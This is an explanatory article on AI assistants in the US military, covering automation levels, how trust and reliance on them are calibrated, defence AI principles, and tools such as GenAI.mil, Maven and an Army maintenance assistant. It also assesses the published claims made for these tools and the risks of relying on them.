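# Trusted AI as a Warfighter Assistant and Automation Tool

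## What a warfighter assistant is and what trusting it means

A warfighter assistant is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks for a member of the armed forces, who remains responsible for the result. "Warfighter" is the US military's word for a service member who takes part in combat operations or directly supports them. Most of the newer assistants run on large language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. US personnel can reach several of them through GenAI.mil, a portal of the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Much of the work is office work. For example, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that an assistant could draft a mandatory report to Congress in five hours, compared with 200 hours for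 staff, according to Fortune (2026).

Suppose a logistics officer on a brigade staff has to get fuel forward before dark and asks an assistant which of three supply routes is open. The software searches the engineers' road reports, the weather data and the latest intelligence summaries, then returns two sentences saying that Route B is open and Route A has a damaged bridge. It doesn't mention Route C. The officer can send the convoy down Route B at once or call the engineers first.

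Used this way, the assistant is a decision-support system. It gathers and analyses information or recommends an action, and a person accepts or rejects the result. If the officer could also tell it to reserve the trucks, write the movement order and send it to the drivers, and it used other software to do so, it would be an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a given goal.

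Both versions are automation, since a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do, but autonomy is narrower. In *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the National Academies distinguish the two by freedom to choose: an automated system follows rigid rules and leaves everything else to its operator, while an autonomous one can form several courses of action and select one to reach its objective. A language-model assistant fits neither description well, because it doesn't follow rigid rules to produce its answer and doesn't dispatch the convoy itself. For the officer's purposes, it is automation with very little autonomy. Unlike the autonomous weapons that dominate public argument about military AI, it can do harm only through her decisions, so how she treats its answer matters a great deal.

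### Stages and levels of automation

"How automated is it?" is too coarse a question to ask of such a tool. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others. In the supply-route case the range looks roughly like this:

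| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The software lists every road report and the officer opens the ones she wants | The software picks the relevant reports and leaves the rest out of sight |
| Analysing information | The software plots reported obstacles on a map | The software merges all reports into one verdict: "Route B is open" |
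| Selecting an action | The software sets out three routes with times and risks | The software selects Route B without offering alternatives |
| Carrying out the action | The software fills in a movement order for the officer to send | The software sends the order to the drivers |

Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale for the levels, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a scale of five modes in a paper on aviation. In the first, the human decides and acts alone. In the second, decision support, the system makes suggestions but the human decides and acts. In the third, the system decides and acts with the human's agreement. In the fourth, it decides and acts unless the human vetoes. In the fifth, the human does nothing.

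The officer's assistant works in the second mode, so a procurement official could truthfully say that a human makes the decision. But the officer's control may be limited, because the acquisition and analysis stages are highly automated and happen before she reads "Route B is open". If the search missed a report of mines on that road, she cannot weigh the report because she does not know it exists.

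In a 2020 paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale of automation levels covers only situations in which more automation has to mean less human control, and that it suggests full automation as the goal. He also recalls that Sheridan himself was surprised, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the published levels. Shneiderman's objection is a strong one for assistants, because software could automate the plotting of every obstacle on every road and leave the officer with more control over the decision than she had with a paper map. The stages hold up better than the levels and are the part worth keeping for describing what a given tool does.

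### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Whether the officer ought to ring the engineers depends on how good the assistant is. Whether she does ring them depends on what she thinks of it, and on whether she has ten minutes to spare. Everyday speech uses "trust" for all of this. The research literature needs three words:

- Trustworthiness is a property of the system: how far it does what its users need under stated conditions.
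- Trust is an attitude of the user: the expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation.
- Reliance is behaviour: the user acts on the system's output.

The separation of attitude from behaviour comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later work on the subject still builds on. Lee and See found competing definitions of trust. The most widely used, published by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Other writers had equated trust with the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a standard model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances permit. They define trust as the attitude. Trust also requires something at stake and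 some uncertainty, so an officer who can see the whole road from her window does not have to trust anyone about it.

Reliance depends on more than trust. Lee and See name workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the tool as other factors. An officer may trust the assistant but not use it because she can ask the engineer at the next desk. Or she may distrust it but send a convoy on its advice because the telephone line is down and she can't call anyone. Someone who judged her trust from a log of accepted answers would wrongly conclude that she distrusted the assistant in the first case and trusted it in the second.

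Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Experimenters study related failures under the names automation bias and algorithm aversion.

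In the supply-route case, the officer can trust the assistant too much or too little. Suppose it has given correct answers for two weeks, mainly because nothing on the roads has changed. Then the river rises, the engineers' reports come in a day late, and the assistant gives equally confident answers based on yesterday's data. The officer has never caught it in an error, so she sends the convoy, relying on a record from easier conditions even though the system has become unreliable. Now suppose instead that the assistant once reported a road open after a landslide had blocked it. Word spread through the headquarters, and the staff went back to telephoning. Technicians have since repaired the data feed, and the assistant is now more accurate than the telephone, but nobody finds out. Lee and See count gossip and reputation among the sources of trust, and an officer who arrived last week can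 inherit the distrust without having seen the failure.

Calibration in this sense describes the overall level of trust, which can mislead, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large fall in accuracy produces only a slight fall in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity accepts the assistant's answers about road closures but checks its answers about bridge loads, where it has done badly. If her trust has high temporal specificity, she lowers it on the day the river rises, before the assistant gives its first wrong answer.

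To do that she needs evidence. Lee and See sort it into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). The two good weeks are evidence of performance only. Asking how old the reports behind the answer were, which is a question about process, would have exposed the problem. Asking about purpose might also have exposed it, if the developers had built the tool to draft correspondence. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one kind of evidence is fragile, while trust based on several tends to be stable.

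Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard than calibration. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. They define appropriate reliance case by case, as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Suppose an officer always follows an assistant that is right about routes 95 times in 100. She is well calibrated overall because her high trust fits its high accuracy. By the stricter standard she is merely complying, because she also follows the five wrong answers.

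The right standard depends on how much harm the five errors do and whether she could have spotted them. Expecting a user to detect every error is demanding, since someone who could always do so would hardly need the advice. Still, a staff measures neither thing if it measures only how much its officers like the tool. The review is also limited for military readers because 20 of its 22 studies used novices, and the most common settings were education, business and leisure.

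### "Trusted AI" in US defence

The US defence establishment has used the phrase "trusted AI" more loosely. Its starting point is a set of ethical principles that the department announced on 24 February 2020. They apply to combat and non-combat functions alike, as JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles* (2021) explains (the JAIC, or Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the department's AI office at the time), so a staff assistant falls under them as much as a weapon does. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months on the draft. There are five principles, which Lopez, in *Pentagon Adopts Five Principles Of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, sets out in full:

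- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it works in use, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
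- Governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

None of the five is called "trusted". The fourth comes closest to trustworthiness as defined above, because it ties the judgement to stated uses. It is also the hardest for a general-purpose assistant to meet, because a chat tool accepts any question, and quite possibly nobody listed "is Route B open?" among its well-defined uses.

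A year later, the emphasis had shifted to people's attitudes. Popular Science's *How do you make AI trustworthy?* reports a June 2021 speech in which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that operators must trust the outcomes of AI systems, commanders their legal and ethical foundations, and the public the values built into them. By Lee and See's reasoning, this goal is misstated, because operators should trust the outcomes of good systems and distrust those of bad ones. A campaign to raise trust in all systems does harm wherever a system is poor.

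A research programme with "Trusted AI" in its name launched the same month. It belongs to SCALE (Scalable Asymmetric Lifecycle Engagement), a scheme funded by the Pentagon's research and engineering office to train a defence workforce in microelectronics and related fields. The Crane Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a navy laboratory, leads the technical side. According to *NSWC Crane, IU, Notre Dame, and Purdue team up* (Miller, 2021), Indiana and Notre Dame lead the academic research, and Purdue manages the consortium. Students work on problems that Crane supplies, so that the programme produces both tools and trained people.

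The motive was speed as much as safety. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Husted, 2022), a set of slides by Crane's chief scientist for cyber and electromagnetic warfare, describes a focus on operational testing of AI to deploy it sooner, with $5 million that Congress had added to the budget. In an operational test, typical users do realistic tasks under realistic conditions. The reasoning is that commanders will not field AI that nobody can vouch for, and that the department lacked the methods and people to vouch for it.

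Notre Dame's project page, *Trusted AI*, lists five projects:

- Human-machine pairing, under Adam Czajka, develops a cycle in which people and AI systems supervise and learn from each other, with trials in computer vision and security.
- Trust and verifiability, also under Czajka, builds tests for "black-box" models, those whose training data and algorithms the tester cannot see, as is common with proprietary products.
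- Statistical analysis of neural networks, under Chris Sweet, looks for weak points in a model, both accidental ones and those an adversary has planted.
- Knowledge representation, under Paul Brenner, turns poorly structured text into knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) to help find the causes of mission or weapon failures.
- Framework infrastructure, under Charles Vardeman, joins the tools in one system where Crane's testers can define, document and partly automate their work.

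Brenner's project is the closest to the officer's assistant because both must extract answers from messy military text. The black-box work is also relevant, since a unit that uses a commercial language model will rarely see how the model works internally.

The programme's materials do not consistently distinguish trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, a property of the AI. Miller writes of a framework "to assess the level of trust" in AI, while Husted refers on one slide to assessing trustworthiness and writes on another that "trust is not optional" when lives depend on AI. But one of Husted's listed aims is sound: to measure how far people trust an algorithm and link the result to how trustworthy the algorithm is. Someone with both measurements could tell whether trust was calibrated. Trustworthiness is broad, however. Notre Dame's page lists six dimensions of it (safety and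 robustness, fairness, privacy, sustainability, accountability and explainability), and a system can do well on several of them and still be wrong about the bridge.

### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The Defense Department's five ethical principles for AI appear to be in force, though weakly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still treated them as adopted policy, along with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. No public order withdrawing the principles has come to light. The department's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a "historical collection" banner on its web page, but the banner does not repeal them.

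The policy around them has changed a good deal. The department's AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026), puts speed first. Its section on "responsible AI" is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). In June, a presidential memorandum asked for national-security AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). Procurement guidance has since also required language models to meet standards of "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. An assistant that acknowledged uncertainty would have told the officer that its road reports were a day old.

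The older commitments may have little binding force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction". The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, but four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete in April.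 A programme office can use the principles as goals, but the logistics officer cannot rely on them as assurance that anyone has tested her assistant on road reports.

For software, the department has gone further and regulated reliance on AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must check it however much they trust the tool.

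## The work that military assistants now automate

The AI assistants available to most US service members do paperwork. The GenAI.mil platform opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), from the department's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), said more models would follow. Users log in with a department access card, as Federal Times reported at the launch, and they include civilian employees and contractors as well as service members.

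The user types a question or uploads files, and the model returns text, such as a summary of a regulation or a draft memo. It can also search the web, run longer research tasks and draw answers from the user's own documents, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Of the four stages of automation, it mostly covers acquiring and analysing information. The user decides what the memo should recommend and whether to send it. This division of work is changing because people can also build agents on the platform. CDAO (2026) counted hundreds of thousands of agents in the first six months.

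The portal's security rating is Impact Level 5, so it can handle sensitive information but not classified information. Intelligence summaries are usually classified, so the logistics officer in the supply-route example could ask GenAI.mil about trucking regulations but probably not whether Route B is open. The department plans to bring the platform to higher classification levels, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

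For most of its first nine months, GenAI.mil offered only Gemini, although officials had said at the launch that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Grok again in January 2026. Personnel could first use ChatGPT and Grok on the platform on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT Mil, the military version, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's examples for Grok are market research for equipment buyers and supply-chain management for logisticians.

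Claude never arrived. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred use of the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

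Narrower assistants do similar work from a fixed set of documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for Army recruiters. A recruiter explains an applicant's situation and asks which waiver the applicant needs, and the chatbot answers from a library of approved Army procedures. Such a tool is easier to judge than GenAI.mil because its developers know roughly which questions it will get and where the right answers are.

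### What the user counts show

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million GenAI.mil users in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the total had reached almost 1.7 million by 2 July. The department still gave the figure as 1.7 million at the end of August, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Either growth had slowed sharply over the summer or officials were repeating an old number.

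These figures count people who have used the platform at some point. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the June figure as daily users, which is almost certainly wrong. In May the department reported 1.3 million users and a little over 57 million prompts since the launch. If 1.5 million people each sent one prompt a day, they would pass 57 million in 38 days. The May totals work out to about 44 prompts per user over more than five months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the start. That average probably combines a few heavy users with a great many people who tried the platform once.

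Vincent reported that the Navy has made GenAI.mil the mandated platform for all its users, so orders also account for some of the total. Prompt logs also don't show whether the resulting memo was any good or was ever sent. The numbers are therefore decent evidence that the department has given a very large workforce access to language models, but no evidence that its units plan, supply or fight better as a result.

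### Wingman and the last stage

DefenseScoop's *A first look at CDAO’s new ‘Wingman’ work* (2026) describes Wingman, a platform that the CDAO wants to spread across the department, as a kit that staff use to build their own digital assistants for repetitive, compliance-driven tasks. It is meant for the procedures that a draft from a chat assistant must still go through. Its intended users are financial analysts, contracting staff and logisticians, who give it forms, records and rules and get back a completed document or a finished step in a process. One pilot assistant writes job descriptions and checks them against the requirements before publication.

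Wingman combines language models with robotic process automation, an older technique in which software repeats fixed steps across several programs, such as copying a number from one form to another. A language model is less predictable than the fixed steps around it, and because nobody has to do each step by hand, a mistake in the draft can get through more of the process before anyone reads it.

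The number of staff hours Wingman saves depends on how much checking staff still do. A contracting officer who reads every line of a generated memorandum saves only the typing, while skipping the review saves more time but also delegates a judgement to Wingman.

### Flight debriefs with ARCADE

Mission work involves the same tradeoff between saving time and checking answers, but wrong answers matter more. ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine) is an assistant for post-flight debriefs, in which pilots review why a mission unfolded as it did. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing it with a US Air Force unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that experiments with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside human pilots.

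If an uncrewed jet turned away from the formation at a bad moment, pilots at the debrief must work out why from its recorded data alone. ARCADE takes in the information prepared before the mission and the data recorded in flight, and pilots then question it in ordinary language. It automates only the analysis stage, and the pilots decide on any change of tactics.

The laboratory delivered a prototype of ARCADE to the unit in early July for user testing. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, argues that the tool could save pilots a lot of time, because a debrief may raise dozens of questions that they would otherwise have to answer from the raw data themselves. That is plausible, but the laboratory doesn't report any measurement of the time saved. Andrew Heier, who leads the programme, names invented answers and bias as problems, and adds that commercial language models don't use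 the language of Air Force pilots.

A debrief is a fairly safe place to try such a tool, because nobody is under fire and the raw data is available to check. But a language model can give a plausible explanation of why the uncrewed jet turned away that does not match what the jet's software computed, and pilots who accept it will fly the next mission with a false idea of how the jet works.

### Maven, from detection to strike

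The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, reaches all four stages. Its users are in the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations around the world), the intelligence agencies and NATO allies, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

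Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The user can select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons are in range. The software ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

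Before Maven, staff did much of this by carrying information between machines. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, counted eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, estimated that staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, most of Maven's value comes from putting the data in one place, and an ordinary database with good connections would provide a fair part of that value.

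Language models, a later addition, let analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions, so the Pentagon's main targeting system relied on a company that the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk.

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed, but doesn't show how it arrived at the earlier figure. The opening day of a planned campaign normally draws on targets that staffs have prepared over weeks or months, so the total is better evidence of how fast US forces could assign and attack targets than of how fast Maven could find new ones. CSIS also claims that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. Most of the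 argument about Maven depends on this claim, but CSIS offers no error rates to support it.

Ukraine's Delta system combines intelligence from many sources to support its forces' military decisions, mostly about targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) groups it with Maven and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender. It also cites a 2024 paper by Kateryna Bondar, who asks in the title whether Ukraine already has a working version of the connected command network that the Pentagon is still trying to complete. Neither comparison includes figures for Delta's speed or accuracy.

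### Twenty people against two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people in its own cell. The Iraq cell, which dealt with urgent targets and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison is the source of the best-known claim for any military assistant, that 20 people using Maven can do the work of 2,000, but it is more limited than that claim.

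The corps achieved this in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

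Her paper does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or something else. Probasco explains that the details of an operational system were not appropriate to publish. The paper also gives no accuracy figure, so a reader cannot tell whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000.

The comparison also cannot isolate what Maven's AI contributed, because the two teams worked in very different conditions. One was fighting a war against an enemy who moved, hid and shot back. The other was shooting at practice targets, with the benefit of twenty more years of progress in satellites, networks and computing. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them to use it and noting what frustrated them. Probasco does not say whether the 20 people include any of these engineers.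 A fair test would give two similar staffs the same targets on the same day, one with Maven and one without, and count the errors of both.

Later papers have made the claim sound firmer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 accomplished work that had required 2,000, while CSIS dates the same result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Both cite the 2024 paper, so they repeat its finding without adding independent evidence. The finding still deserves attention because even a tenfold reduction, from 2,000 people to 200, would free most of a headquarters for other work.

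The soldiers' behaviour is the more reassuring evidence in Probasco's paper. They began as sceptics, and later noticed that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed and reported the problem to the developers. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Their trust changed with what the system could do at the time, which is close to what Lee and See meant by calibration.

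That habit may not survive at higher speed. Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people doing nothing else, each person would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

### Ammunition resupply, step by step

Faster targeting empties ammunition stocks faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore propose extending Maven to the resupply of artillery units, a job that staffs now do largely with spreadsheets, slides, emails and calls. The work has four steps:

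1. Planners forecast how much the guns will fire. Maven already holds the current and planned targets, so it has most of what this step needs.
2. Units report what they have left and what they expect to use over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is working on a digital replacement, which Maven could read directly.
3. Logisticians check the reports, find out what the depots hold and write an order by hand. With depot stocks in the system, Maven could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.
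4. Planners match ammunition to trucks, crews and roads, and clear the movement with the units whose ground it crosses. A live route map and scheduling software of the kind that parcel companies use could produce a delivery plan in minutes.

Suppose a battery expects to fire 240 shells tomorrow, and its last report, made at dawn, shows 180 in stock. Leaving reserves aside, the software drafts an order for 60. But the battery has fired 80 shells since dawn, so it has 100 left and needs 140 more, and the order is 80 short. The software's arithmetic is correct, and the commander who reviews the draft sees nothing wrong with it. Only someone who knows how old the report is, or who calls the battery, can catch the error.

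Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also identify data as the main obstacle. Companies such as UPS already run the necessary scheduling software, but they know where their vans, drivers and parcels are. The military's equivalent information is held by individual units, often in their own formats, and its owners are reluctant to share it. In October 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency was still working to establish a single authoritative source for its supply data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The proposal acknowledges that the comparison with UPS is limited, since UPS does not deliver off-road or under attack.

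The system does not exist, so its benefits and risks are both forecasts, though the risks follow from the design. Staff may stop cross-checking stock reports because they assume the software has done it. Commanders who see a plan appear in minutes may cut the people and time that judgement still requires, leaving nobody at headquarters who can do the job by hand when the system fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would keep language models in narrow roles and leave the planning to conventional scheduling software, which seems right for a problem that is mostly counting and routing.

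### Claims of speed and complaints from users

Officials usually describe the benefits of assistants as time saved. Their public claims vary a good deal in how much they disclose:

| Claimed gain | Who claims it | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks on GenAI.mil take days instead of months | CDAO | A general statement |
| A cyber workflow takes 15 hours instead of 100 | Capt. Ryan Hetrick, whose team built the agent, in MeriTalk | Two times for one workflow |
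| A spot report takes 90 seconds instead of about 20 minutes | Hetrick, in MeriTalk | Two times for one process |
| Army procurement saves over 687,000 hours and $37 million a year with more than 150 automated workflows | Elizabeth Chirico, a CDAO programme director, in DefenseScoop | Totals without a method |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An anonymous intelligence official, quoted by CSIS | A personal estimate |

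Hetrick's two claims come closest to measurement because each compares a time before with a time after. But Hetrick heads the team that built the tools, and neither claim includes an error rate or the number of trials. Chirico's two totals, $37 million and 687,000 hours, may come from a single estimate. Dividing the first by the second gives about $54 an hour, which looks like a labour rate, so someone may have estimated the hours and multiplied them by that rate. None of these figures shows whether the work was as good as before or how people used the time they saved.

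There is less evidence from users, and it is older. Most of it dates from the weeks after GenAI.mil's launch, when DefenseScoop interviewed personnel, whose comments BGR summarises. Some praised the platform as useful for memos, slides and award recommendations. Others doubted that it did more than an ordinary commercial chatbot, or asked what it added to earlier military tools such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. Several worried about invented answers and leaks of sensitive data. The department had promised that grounding the model in Google search results would reduce invented answers, but some users feared that those results would contaminate their work.

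At launch, staff found a pop-up on their screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link, and several thought it meant someone had broken into the network. Later that day, Hegseth told them in a memo to start using the platform immediately. The Pentagon had promised free training, but users complained that they had no training or technical guidance when the tool appeared.

These complaints come from people who chose to speak to a reporter, and no published survey shows how common they are. GenAI.mil has since added ChatGPT and Grok, which partly resolves the objection that it tied users to one supplier. The complaints and the official claims can both be true, because an assistant can write an award recommendation in a minute and still be of little use in the field.

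### Faster targeting and restraint

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli scholars of international law, argue that a system like Maven could make war more destructive even if it were as fast as claimed and its users made no mistakes. Shereshevsky sets out their reasoning in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

The law of armed conflict forbids some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but it does not require an army to attack everything it may lawfully attack. Armies have held back, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find and process more targets. The law never imposed this last limit, so no legal rule takes its place when software removes it. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, which is more than 18,000 a year.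 If an army strikes most of them, destruction rises enormously even though each strike is lawful on its own.

As one remedy, the two scholars consider tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military gain. Strikes that rely on a decision-support system could be presumed unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or permitted only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that somebody would have to define a high-value target, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

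Target lists are only one limit on destruction. An army also needs aircraft, shells and crews, so a longer list doesn't help if it has run out of ammunition. But the resupply proposal would loosen one of these other limits. Shereshevsky accepts that better information might also help an army spare civilians.

Shereshevsky stresses that his argument is theoretical, and the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran cannot settle it. The strikes show what US forces were able to do, but to detect a loss of restraint we would need to know how many lawful targets commanders left alone, with and without Maven. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies fighting a hated enemy in dense cities would destroy much less without these systems, or would attack as widely as their human staffs could manage.

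## How an assistant produces an answer and where errors enter

Repairing a broken generator is a clearer example of how an assistant works than producing a target list, because the right answer is usually in a manual and anyone can look it up. The US Army's Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance tool (AIAM) answers questions of this kind. *CECOM ILSC transforms in contact to support the Army* (Abuhantash, Armstead and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a soldier whose generator will not start after several attempts. The soldier names the generator and describes the fault, and the assistant returns troubleshooting steps and repair instructions. If they don't work, a human specialist takes over, first remotely and then in person.

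The Army's articles on AIAM describe what soldiers see and give few details of the software behind it. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) published the full design of a similar assistant for the Brazilian Air Force, and AIAM probably works much the same way.

### From the soldier's question to a cited answer

During a six-day unit test in 2025, soldiers gave AIAM the equipment's national stock number, a code that identifies each type of item in the supply system, and then described the problem. A description could be as short as "screen broke" (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing*). Errors can enter at this step, before any AI runs. A soldier who copies the stock number from the wrong machine will get instructions for that machine instead of the broken one. A description like "won't start" leaves out whether a generator's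 engine turns over, which helps distinguish a flat battery from a fuel fault.

The software also checks who is asking. Chmielewski (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* that AIAM opened first to Army holders of the department's access card and went live for the other services in March 2026. The card identifies the user but doesn't determine which documents an answer may draw on. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) warns of data spillage, in which protected information reaches people or systems that should not have it. It also describes "classification by combination", where unclassified facts become classified once someone puts them together. An assistant routinely combines facts, so it could produce classified information without anyone noticing. The access check can also fail by hiding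 the relevant manual from the soldier's account, in which case the software searches only the remaining documents.

To prepare for retrieval, the Brazilian software cuts each manual in advance into passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighboring passages overlap by 128 tokens so that a sentence on a boundary stays whole in one of them. A separate model, an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software turns it into the same kind of list and calculates its cosine similarity to each passage, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), where *q* and *d* are the lists for the question and the passage. The similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The software takes the 20 most similar passages, scores each against the question with a slower model, and keeps at most five.

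A passage can resemble a question without helping to answer it. The page that would solve a soldier's generator problem may mention only a fuel solenoid, so a page about a different generator that won't start may match the question more closely. An assistant can also retrieve a useful passage but fail to pass it to the language model. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) describes MATE, his assistant for fighter pilots. MATE retrieved five segments of 1,200 characters but passed only 4,000 characters to the language model, so the model received about three of the five in full.

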